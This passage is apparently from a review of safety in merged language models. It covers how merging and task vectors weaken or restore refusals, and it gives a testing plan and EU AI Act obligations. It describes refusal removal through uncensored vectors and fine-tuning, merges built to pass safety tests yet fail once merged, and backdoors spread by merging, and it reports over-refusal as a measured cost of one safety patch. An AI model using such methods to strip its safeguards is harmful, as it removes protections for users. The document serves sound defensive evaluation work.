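A bigger weakness is that a base model is partly safe because it is hard to use. Gemma's base model followed only 19% of the instructions in IFEval, so it would often fail at a harmful task even when it didn't refuse. A blend may follow instructions almost as well as the instruct model while refusing much less. The next table combines Gemma's real IFEval scores with made-up refusal rates, and assumes that following instructions and refusing are independent.

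| Model | Can follow the instructions | Does not refuse | Carries out a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 19% | 95% | 18% |
| Blend, λ = 0.9 | 76% | 40% | 30% |
| Instruct | 77% | 5% | 4% |

On these numbers, the blend is more dangerous than either parent, even though it lies between them on both factors that matter. Nobody has measured whether real blends behave this way, but the possibility means we can't infer from the blend's position on the line that it is at least as safe as the base model.

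A better argument for a similar conclusion is that anyone who can download an instruct model can fine-tune its refusals away, as Peng and colleagues did with ten examples, so a blend with weak refusals may add little to what the public can already get. But this argument is about total risk to the world. A company that replaces its instruct model with a blend needs to know how the two compare, and the blend compared badly on ToxiGen.

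### Merging a fine-tuned model with its earlier self

LoX is meant to protect a model's refusals before fine-tuning weakens them. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, repair the damage afterwards by averaging the fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it came from. The safety-trained model is at λ = 0 and the fine-tuned one at λ = 1, so lowering λ restores safety, whereas moving a safety-trained model back toward its base model removes it.

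The largest improvement was in Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. Its ASR on AdvBench rose from 0% to 30.1% with fine-tuning and fell to 0.3% after merging. The table gives ASR on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and task | Safety-trained | Fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, medical advice | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% |
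| Llama 3, reasoning | 1.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3, code | 1.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 9.1% | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical advice | 9.1% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | 9.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

Merging helped most where fine-tuning had reduced safety the most. The Qwen model for tool use hadn't lost any safety, and merging made it slightly less safe.

The merged models also kept their new skills. The merged Llama model scored 69.2% on reasoning, compared with 67.8% for the fine-tuned model. Under Springer and colleagues' damage formula, half of a fine-tuning update does a quarter of the damage to safety. If skill grows roughly in proportion to the update, half of the gain in skill would remain, but the models in these experiments kept more than half.

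Farn and colleagues chose λ by performance on the new task, without considering safety. This may explain why, in the medical experiment, SLERP left an ASR of 24.3% and plain averaging left 4.1%. The gap is odd because the two methods produce nearly the same weights at the same λ when the models are this close together. SLERP's medical score was a little higher, so its chosen λ was probably nearer the fine-tuned model. If so, a developer who follows this recipe could get either ASR, depending on small differences in a score that doesn't measure refusals.

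The team tested only direct harmful requests, not jailbreaks.

### Adding safety training to a specialist that never had it

Averaging with an earlier version can't help a specialist built directly on a base model, because no earlier version was safe. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) adds the safety update from another model. Its method, MergeAlign, adds the task vectors of the specialist and a general instruct model, both at full strength, to the base model they share.

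They applied it to medical and financial specialist models based on Llama-3-8B. The attack success rate (ASR) in the table is again 100% minus the share of safe replies, here measured on 3,021 BeaverTails prompts.

| Model | Medical score | Medical ASR | Finance score | Finance ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 61.4% | 32.2% | 74.5% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.1% | 0.7% | 70.8% | 0.7% |
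| SLERP blend | 62.2% | 4.5% | 73.2% | 3.7% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3% | 0.3% | 74.1% | 0.3% |

MergeAlign matched the instruct model's safety and kept nearly all of the specialists' knowledge. The SLERP blend, which gave each parent about half the weight on average, was less safe. The gap was wider on a second set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, where the attack success rate was 7.7% for the medical blend and 1.7% for MergeAlign. Reducing the coefficients below 1 also made MergeAlign worse. These results fit the idea that averaging dilutes the safety update.

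Adding two full task vectors carries the risks of extrapolation. MergeAlign worked on the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B, but on the Math version both safety and mathematical ability fell. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to weight changes. The Math version is also unusually far from the chat model, according to Chen and colleagues' measurements, but distance may not fully explain the result because the coding version also had a long extra round of pretraining.

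Thakkar and colleagues didn't test whether MergeAlign makes models refuse harmless requests. An attack success rate of 0.3% could be partly due to excessive caution, which medical and financial exam questions would not reveal.

### A safety patch and its cost in wrong refusals

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) did measure that drawback. Its method edits the weights without merging in a second model. It compares a safety-trained model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with harmful requests, then permanently changes the weights so that a model's layers write more strongly along that direction. The calculation happens once for each base model, and the resulting patch fits any of its fine-tunes.

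They tested the patch on public fine-tunes whose training they did not control. The table gives averages for each group. Wrong refusals are refusals of harmless requests. Many of the test requests were designed to look suspicious, so the rates are high even before patching.

| Original model | Fine-tunes | ASR before | ASR after | Wrong refusals before | Wrong refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
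| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 49.1% | 40.7% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 35.3% | 31.8% | 73.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 34.0% | 32.8% | 68.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 47.3% | 41.7% | 58.9% | 66.5% |

In the models with 8 and 27 billion weights, the patch added more wrong refusals than it removed harmful answers. Scores for knowledge and reasoning also fell by 2.5 points in the largest models. Small changes in the table don't mean much, because the three AI judges that labeled each reply all agreed only 22.4% of the time. Using a single judge sometimes made a safety gain look like a loss.

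Some of the increase in wrong refusals comes from how the team calculated the direction. Their harmless prompts included the same kinds of borderline requests used to test for wrong refusals. When they used ordinary instructions instead, one Llama fine-tune went from 4.8 points more wrong refusals to 1.2 points fewer. A Qwen fine-tune improved by a similar amount but lost about two thirds of its safety gain.

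The team also compared the patch with adding a safety task vector, made by subtracting a deliberately less safe copy of the instruct model from the instruct model itself. On the eight small Llama fine-tunes, the task vector cut ASR by 5.9 points and wrong refusals by 1.6, while the patch cut ASR by 8.5 points but raised wrong refusals by 2.1. When the team averaged these results with scores for cybersecurity misuse and general ability, the two methods tied, so plain task arithmetic is still a reasonable choice.

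### What decides which outcome a merge gets?

*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) varied several possible causes at once by adding each of two task vectors separately to three safety-trained models. One vector came from fine-tuning on mathematics and the other from an "uncensored" model edited to stop refusing. Four merging methods and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1 gave 120 merged models. The table shows ASR on 400 harmful requests.

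| Safety-trained model | Before merging | With mathematics | With the uncensored vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | As low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | As low as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51% to 65% | 51% to 65% |

The effect depended heavily on how safe the starting model was. Adding the mathematics vector did not make Llama or Qwen less safe, but it made Mistral about as unsafe as the uncensored vector did. Llama and Qwen appeared to become safer mostly because the judges scored requests to reproduce copyrighted text incorrectly.

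In Llama and Qwen, ASR also rose steadily with the coefficient on the uncensored vector. The merging method made hardly any difference, as the ASRs for all four methods were within 3.5 percentage points of each other.

Ma and colleagues explain the contrast between the two vectors by their overlap with the safety update. They estimated which directions in the weights produce refusals, then calculated how much of each task vector lay along them. The uncensored vectors overlapped strongly with these directions and the skill vectors hardly did, so a developer could flag a suspicious parent model before merging, without any test prompts. The check was made easier because the team had estimated the directions from models edited with the same recipe as the ones it flagged. They acknowledge that harm can also arise outside these directions. Mistral's response to mathematics may be an example.

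The size of task vectors can matter even when they don't overlap. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B for different safety tasks. One learned to grade how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-point scale, and the other learned to refuse jailbreaks. Their task vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so neither should have canceled the other. The team then merged the two models with equal weights.

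| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models still refused jailbreaks, so they would pass a test that counted only those refusals, but their grading accuracy collapsed. Guessing would get a quarter of the grades right, so the models had probably stopped giving usable grades. They also answered fewer harmless requests than the original Gemma model, which answered 92.9%.

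The refusal update was four to five times as large as the grading update in every layer, partly because it came from about 29 times as much data. Choudhary and colleagues think this difference in size decided the outcome. To check, they retrained the refusing parent on an equal amount of data. DARE with TIES then preserved more grading (20.0%) and much less refusal (29.2%), as they expected. But the linear average still got only 10.5% of grades right, so size can't be the only cause. Grading four levels of harm may need more than half of its update, while refusing works with less. These results come from one small model and one pair of tasks.

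### Do safe parents make a safe merge?

Merges of safety-trained models often stay safe, at least on simple tests. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2 chat models on five ordinary datasets of instructions, code and mathematics, then merged the resulting specialists in all ten possible pairs. The average attack success rate on plain harmful requests stayed near zero. Every specialist started from a safety-trained model, so the merges kept the whole safety update. This is consistent with Hammoud and colleagues' results, because their specialists were unsafe before merging.

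A merged model with a near-zero attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests may still comply when someone tries to get around its refusals. Ma and colleagues found that Llama and Qwen merges looked about equally safe on a fixed list of requests, but the Qwen merges complied much more often with prompts designed to defeat refusals. Much of that weakness was already present in Qwen before merging, so a merge can inherit a fault that the parent's own safety test missed. Song and Zheng add that a merged model's safety may vary with its capability, so an average over easy requests could hide failures on harder ones.

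Safety results for the parents can also fail to carry over because merging itself can make a model less safe. The three-parent search by Hammoud and colleagues unintentionally produced a model less safe than any of its parents. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone could also do this deliberately, by building models that each pass safety tests but whose merge fails them.

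## How should a synthetic model be tested before deployment?

A synthetic model needs its own tests, because any tests of its parents covered different weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has no standard procedure for testing open-weight models after people modify them. The plan below therefore combines published recommendations with steps inferred from the experiments described so far.

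| Step | What the developer does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record the parents, coefficients and settings | Published work asks for such records; the details are inferred |
| 2 | Check that the parents share a base and represent inputs in similar ways | Published |
| 3 | Choose the scores, and set the results that will stop deployment | Published work recommends several of the scores; the stopping rule is inferred |
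| 4 | Sweep λ finely on both sides of the planned value | Inferred |
| 5 | Score the chosen model on fresh test data | Published studies do this for skills; doing it for safety is inferred |
| 6 | Retest the exact final file with its real chat template and system prompt | Inferred |

### Recording what went into the model

The record should let someone else rebuild the same file, so it should list the exact version of each parent and of the base model, the merging method, the coefficients, the software and its settings, and any random seed. The settings matter because λ = 1 gives either an average or a full sum, depending on whether MergeKit's default scaling is on.

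Casper and colleagues want better ways to identify a public model and find out how people have changed it since its first release. Many people often modify the same open-weight model, which makes it harder to trace who introduced a fault. If a parent model's history is undocumented, researchers can recover part of it from the weights. They have reconstructed family trees of models from weights alone, and statistical tests can show whether two models came from separate training runs. Neither method shows whether anyone tested the parent for safety.

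It also helps to record who published each parent. Song and Zheng describe an attack in which someone builds a model that plants a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off, in models that other people merge it into. They also cite work in which averaging removed a backdoor that a parent already had, so merging can either spread a backdoor or remove it.

### Checking the parents before combining them

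The next check is whether the parents descend from the same base model, since that does more than anything else to make a blend work. Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why closeness helps. For an equal average of two models,

L(θavg) − ½[L(θ1) + L(θ2)] ≤ (K/8) × ‖θ1 − θ2‖²

where K is the steepest curvature of the loss in any direction and the last factor is the squared distance between the parents. Halving the distance cuts the bound to a quarter.

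Testers can't use the bound to approve a merge, because K is probably enormous. It describes the most damaging direction, where even a tiny step can ruin a language model. Distance is more useful as a warning. For example, the Math version of Qwen2.5-7B lies unusually far from the chat model and combined badly with the safety update.

Developers should also run the parents on the same inputs and compare their activations, because conflicting representations predicted merging collapse better than conflicting weights did. The inputs should include harmful requests and long conversations as well as exam questions. If the activations have similar patterns but different scales, the merge may be repairable. Song and Zheng describe work in which rescaling a blended network's activations removed much of the apparent barrier between its parents.

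Passing these checks only means that the merge is worth testing.

### Setting the limits before seeing the scores

A developer who has spent weeks on a merge will be tempted to explain away a bad result, so it's better to write down what counts as a failure before running any tests. The limits in this table are made up, and real ones depend on what the model is for.

| Score | What to test | A result that stops deployment |
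|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Whether replies are readable and end properly | More than 1% of replies are unusable |
| Each skill | Every ability the model should inherit | Any skill is over 5 points below the parent that supplied it |
| Combined skills | Tasks that need two parents' skills at once | The score is below the product's target |
| Refusal | Plain harmful requests and jailbreaks | The upper bound on ASR is above 1% |
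| Wrongful refusal | Harmless requests, including suspicious-looking ones | The rate is over 5 points above the safest parent's |
| Dangerous capabilities | Harmful tasks, with refusals disabled | The model succeeds at a task that every parent fails |

A gain on one test should not offset a failure on another. Some merged models have kept high refusal rates but almost completely lost a skill, and others have kept their skills but lost their refusals, so an overall average would hide the faults that matter most.

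Song and Zheng recommend combining automated scores, standard benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people or programs search for prompts that produce harmful behavior. They warn that merged models may be easier to jailbreak than directly trained ones and may show unsafe behavior that no parent model had. Wrongful refusals and combined skills should also be scored separately, an inference from experiments in which both changed independently of everything else.

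To test for dangerous capabilities, the developer should use a copy of the model that no longer refuses, because a model that refuses a task scores the same zero as one that can't do it. The developer can make this copy by, for example, briefly fine-tuning the model on harmful answers, and should then give it many attempts at each task. Casper and colleagues found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported this kind of adversarial fine-tuning before release. The developer should also test the parent models this way, because without their scores nobody can tell whether the merge created the ability.

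Limits should be stricter if the developer plans to publish the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI couldn't have reversed a release of gpt-oss-120b this way, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

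### Comparing answers one at a time

Two models can have the same score and still answer many questions differently. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025) describes two ways to measure how far a modified model has moved from the original. The paper was written for regulators, but both measures would also suit a developer comparing a merged model with its parents.

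One way to measure the distance between a modified model and the original is to rate each model's capability level in several areas and add up the absolute differences. If the original's levels in four areas are 3, 3, 2 and 4 and the modified model's are 3, 4, 2 and 2, the distance is 0 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

The other is CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, which compares answers to the same multiple-choice questions:

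CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. By chance, they would give the same right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so expected agreement is about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. If they agree on only 65%, CAPA is close to zero, even though each model's accuracy is still 80%. The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it can detect a change before any answer changes.

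Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles for legal purposes, because profiles reflect broad changes. They acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. A merged model whose only change was the loss of its refusals would have a profile distance of zero.

### Sweeping the coefficient

Testing one value of λ doesn't show how close that value is to a sudden change, such as the switch to marked reasoning just above λ = 0.4 in the smaller Qwen3 blends.

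A reasonable approach is to test the model at intervals of 0.1 in λ, then test more values between any two neighbors whose results differ. If a model complies with 2% of harmful requests at λ = 0.5 and 40% at 0.6, the developer tests 0.55 and then keeps halving whichever interval contains the jump. Three tests, including the one at 0.55, narrow the interval to 0.0125.

Halving can miss a narrow range of bad λ values between two good ones, and LoX's uneven results suggest that such ranges may exist. The sweep should therefore include several closely spaced points around the planned λ, such as 0.01 and 0.02 away on each side. For an extrapolated model, the sweep should continue upward until the model fails, so that the developer knows how far the planned λ is from that point.

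With three or more parents, λ becomes a list of coefficients. Testing every combination for three parents, with ten values per coefficient, would take a thousand models. Varying one coefficient at a time and then scaling all of them together takes far fewer. This won't find every interaction, but it covers the most likely mistakes, such as giving one parent too much weight or adding vectors that should have been averaged.

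A score like VISAGE can't replace the sweep, because it measures safety when the weights move in random directions, while a merge moves them in directions learned during training. A flat sweep also doesn't prove that the model's refusals would withstand later fine-tuning.

### Retesting the final file

Developers often change a model after choosing λ, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits, attaching a different chat template (the markers that separate the user's words from the model's) or writing a new system prompt. Any of these can change its behavior, so the last round of tests should use the exact file and settings that users will get.

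Conversion is a particular concern for merges because they often depend on small changes in the weights. One common 16-bit format can't store any number between 1 and about 1.0078. If a weight is 1 in one parent and 1.0078 in the other, their average rounds to one of those values, so the blend gets either the whole change or none of it. These errors may cancel out over billions of weights, but only a test of the converted file can show whether they do. Casper and colleagues list quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, among the modifications known to impair safety.

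Parent models can use different chat templates, and the merged file usually includes only one. Peng and colleagues faced a related problem when measuring refusals along the line from the weights of the base Llama-2-7B to those of its chat version. Because the two models use different formats, the team had to test the whole line twice, once with the chat template and once with plain text. The base model appeared safer with the chat template, partly because of an error in how the test counted refusals.

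### How a detector can miscount refusals

That test looked for stock refusal phrases in each reply. With the chat template, the base model sometimes repeated the system prompt, which included an instruction to avoid harmful content, and the test wrongly counted the repeated text as a refusal. A merge that has lost some of its chat training could also repeat its prompt and look safer than it is.

Gibberish can skew a safety test in either direction. A detector that looks for refusal phrases counts it as a successful attack because it contains none, while a judge that looks for harmful content counts it as safe. If a damaged merge gets 100 harmful requests, refuses 30, answers 20 and writes nonsense for the other 50, the detector counts 70 successful attacks and the judge counts 20.

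| Way of counting | ASR |
|---|---|
| No refusal phrase means success | 70% |
| Only harmful content means success | 20% |
| Harmful answers as a share of readable replies | 40% |

None of these numbers describes the model well. It's better to sort replies into refusals, harmful answers and unusable text, and report all three. The test also needs a separate limit on unusable text, so that a model can't pass a refusal test by giving incoherent replies.

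Peng and colleagues chose phrase detection because it was fast and an earlier study had found that it agreed closely with GPT-4's judgments. But that study tested other models, and synthetic models may produce unusual replies on which the two methods disagree. A person should therefore read a sample of the replies, including some that the detector labeled safe. If the detector misses one harmful answer in five, the developer should divide any upper bound on the failure rate by 0.8.

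Tests of reasoning models should also check that the model marks the end of its reasoning. If a blend leaves out the closing marker, the software may pass the judge the wrong part of the reply.

### Choosing on one test set and judging on another

The point in a sweep that tests as safest can owe its result partly to luck, as can the best of many merges. Suppose 20 versions of a model each comply with 3% of harmful requests, and each is tested on 80 such requests. Any one version has about a 9% chance of showing no failures. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 showed no failures would be about 84%. The real chance is lower because neighboring versions share many mistakes.

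Developers should use one set of requests to choose λ and a separate set for the final score, as in Akiba and colleagues' search. The two sets should also differ in kind, because a merge selected on one list of plain requests may be good only at refusing similar requests. If the final set reveals a problem and the developer changes λ to fix it, that set has become part of the search, and the next version should be tested on a new one.

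### What does a clean result prove?

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent requests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably possible:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger tests, this is close to 3/n.

| Requests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
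|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 520 | 0.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 3 million | 1 in a million |

The first two rows match the sizes of the two test sets that Peng and colleagues used. A service receiving 10,000 harmful requests a day could pass the 520-request test with no failures and still produce up to about 57 harmful answers daily.

These bounds assume that the requests are a random sample of the ones that matter, but public test sets aren't. In Peng and colleagues' tests, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 complied with 5.0% of the 80 requests and 2.5% of the 520. Both sets contain plain requests, so neither measures how often the model would fail against a persistent attacker. Any near-duplicate requests also reduce the effective sample size.

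Test results also depend on how the model samples its replies. Peng and colleagues made their models always choose the most likely next token, which gives one fixed reply to each request. A deployed model usually picks tokens with some randomness, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply once. Testing with the deployed settings and several replies per request can catch some of these failures. But ten replies to each of 520 requests provide less information than 5,200 independent requests, because replies to the same request tend to succeed or fail together.

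Comparing a merge with its parent requires the same care. Suppose the merge fails three times in 520 trials and the parent never fails. If the two were equally safe, each failure would be equally likely to come from either model, and all three would come from the merge one time in eight. This result is too weak to show that merging did harm. Five failures to none would happen by chance one time in 32.

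### Estimating failures too rare to see

Directly testing for a failure that happens once in a million replies takes millions of replies. Logit Path Extrapolation, a 2026 method, tries to avoid this by using a less safe version of the same model, in which such failures are common.

A language model calculates each token's probability from a score called a logit. The method runs both models on the same text and blends their logits:

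blended logits = α × (logits of the model) + (1 − α) × (logits of the less safe variant)

The method picks a token from the blend, adds it to the text and repeats. At α = 0 the replies come from the variant, and at α = 1 they come from the model under test. The method blends only outputs, so neither model's weights change.

A hypothetical example shows why it can work. Suppose a single choice determines whether a model complies, and the variant complies 90% of the time while the real model complies once in a million attempts.

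| α | Chance of complying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.30% |
| 0.75 | 0.0055% |
| 1 | 0.0001% |

From α = 0.25 onward, each step divides the chance of failure by roughly 50, so its logarithm falls almost linearly. Extending a line through the values at 0.25 and 0.5 gives an estimate of 1.3 failures in a million at α = 1, close to the true rate. The developer can make this estimate without measuring any failure rate below 0.30%.

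The researchers tested the method on Qwen3-4B, using an abliterated copy as the variant. They started near the real model and lowered α in steps of 0.05, sampling ten replies at each step, until at least half complied. Then they worked back toward α = 1, sampling 13 to 100 replies at each step, and stopped when none complied. They fitted a line to the logarithms of the compliance rates.

The test started with 200 harmful requests from a public set and kept only those the model had not complied with in any of 100 replies. The task was to distinguish requests that got at least one harmful answer in 100,000 replies from those that got none. Logit Path Extrapolation matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies. It also beat importance sampling, an older method that draws replies from the less safe variant and weights each one by how likely the real model is to write it.

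The thirtyfold reduction in replies applies to sorting requests into riskier and safer ones. The method may not estimate each failure rate as precisely as 30 times as many replies would, so a developer can't just divide the three million in the earlier table by 30.

### Can the straight line be assumed for a synthetic model?

Testers should check that the straight line holds for a synthetic model before relying on it. The researchers describe it as an observation that may not hold elsewhere, and they tested it on one conventionally trained model with 4 billion weights. Sudden jumps along a line between two sets of weights don't directly contradict their observation, because the method doesn't change the weights. But a synthetic model may also fail in ways that are no more common in its less safe variant.

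For instance, suppose merging created a fault that makes a model comply once in 100,000 replies, whatever the value of α, and ordinary compliance falls along a straight line to one in ten million at α = 1. A fit to points where ordinary compliance is common would predict one in ten million at α = 1, but the real rate would be about a hundred times higher. Errors of this kind make the model look safer than it is.

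Finding a suitable variant may also be hard. An uncensored parent would work only if it used the same list of tokens, and it might fail quite differently from the merge. An abliterated copy of the finished merge is probably closer. Whichever variant is used, it makes sense to try the method first on failures that are rare but still countable. If the line predicts one failure in 1,000 replies, 10,000 direct replies should contain about ten. If they do, a projection to rarer failures is more believable, though there could still be a hidden fault like the one in the example.

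The same shortcut would be riskier with λ in place of α, because refusals can collapse suddenly as the weights move.

### Who has to do the testing?

In the European Union, how a synthetic model should be tested depends partly on who counts as its provider under the AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks. The Act presumes such risk for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

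The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone who modifies another provider's model as the new provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission uses whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

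Merging takes almost no compute. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model with 1.54 billion weights took about 1.66 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold would be about a third of that, or 5.5 × 10²². Averaging two models of that size takes one addition and one multiplication per weight, or about 3 × 10⁹ operations. The threshold is about 18 trillion times higher, so the merge would fall below it however much it changed the model's behavior.

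In an annex, the Commission says that when a developer creates a model by merging or averaging weights, the new model's cumulative total should include the compute used to train its parents. It does not explain whether another parent's training compute also counts toward the one-third test. If it does, merging in a separately trained model of similar size would easily exceed the one-third threshold. Read literally, the annex also means that if a company merged two of its own models, each trained separately with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the merged model would be above the systemic-risk threshold even though neither parent was.

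A person who modifies a model might also be a provider without meeting the indicator. For example, a merge that removed the refusals from a systemic-risk model could significantly change its risk with very little computing, which might be enough under the guidelines' general principle. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is worded more narrowly, so that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, specifically when they pass the one-third threshold. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

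The rules are clearer for companies that merge their own models. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after the main pretraining run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it lists weight merging among the techniques that make one model hard to separate from the next. The provider must keep the documentation current and, for a systemic-risk model, continue assessing the risks. These duties are now enforceable. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026 and sent its first formal requests to providers on August 24.

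But even a hobbyist who did become the provider of a merged 7-billion-weight model would mostly have to do paperwork. The duties would cover only the modification, open-source releases are exempt from some of them, and adversarial testing is required only for systemic-risk models.

A rule based on behavior would fit merging better than one based on computing power. In an external study for the Commission's research center, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring how much a modified model's behavior has changed, but leave the threshold to policymakers. Their list of modifications that can change behavior includes fine-tuning, pruning and quantization but not merging, though they say the list is incomplete. Under such a rule, regulators would need to measure refusals as well as capabilities.

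Separate rules apply to AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring and medicine. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, someone who substantially modifies such a system may become its new provider. One example in the paper is a vendor that replaces the model inside a hiring tool with a newer version. Whether that change is substantial depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated it. The same reasoning would presumably apply to swapping in a merged model. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028.

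CERRE also gives a reason to test the whole system. In its hospital example, one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, and others use that rating to advise on anesthesia and set alarms on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate but changes what a high rating means, so the others may get worse even though they haven't changed. A merged model could have the same effect on other software that uses its output.

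The law probably doesn't require anyone to test refusals for most merges made by outsiders. Whoever makes the final file should run these tests, because they know the parent models and coefficients. Whoever deploys the model should repeat the tests with their own system prompt.

### What should the original developer test?

Someone who publishes a model's weights can expect other people to merge it with other models. Casper and colleagues argue that developers should test open-weight models against the modifications users are likely to make, and they list merging among the modifications known to weaken safety. Most research on making models resist such changes has been about fine-tuning. Researchers still need to test merging and several other methods against models trained to resist tampering.

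Before release, a developer could average a new model with an uncensored fine-tune of it, or with the kinds of specialist models people already merge, and measure refusals at several values of λ. Downstream users could learn from the results which blends are risky. The tests would not stop an attacker, because even defenses designed to resist fine-tuning have typically failed within several hundred training steps when independent teams attacked them.

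Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, so that a developer can watch for problems before the weights become public. A developer could first offer a merge through a hosted service, for example. They also call for more efficient ways to evaluate thousands of models at once, because sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find the models that break their rules. A modest start would be to run a short standard test of refusals and coherence on every upload that lists more than one parent, though this would miss merges with unlisted parents.

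### When is lighter testing enough?

The full plan is expensive, and many merges don't need all of it. A hobbyist can't track the hundreds of metrics that Cohere did. If testing cost more than the merge saved, people would skip it or stop making useful models. Testing a small open model for rare misuse is also less useful because its refusals are easy to remove.

Lighter testing is easiest to justify for an average of neighboring checkpoints from one training run, such as SK Telecom's. The average is unlikely to have a dangerous ability that none of those checkpoints has. If the developer has already tested one of them thoroughly, it seems reasonable to skip the fine sweep and the dangerous-capability tests.

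A synthetic model should count as "small and well understood" only if its parents come from the same stage of the same training run, both parents have passed safety tests, and it lies between them. A small coefficient or a short distance isn't enough. Gemma lost most of its gain on a toxicity test at λ = 0.9, and fine-tuning on harmful examples can remove refusals with a tiny change in weights. This definition excludes every extrapolation and any blend of a chat model with its base model, whatever the λ.

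Even the lightest version of this testing should check the final file for coherence, refusal of harmful requests and wrongful refusal of harmless ones. A few hundred requests of each kind take very little compute compared with training a model, and they would catch the large failures that merging experiments have found most often.
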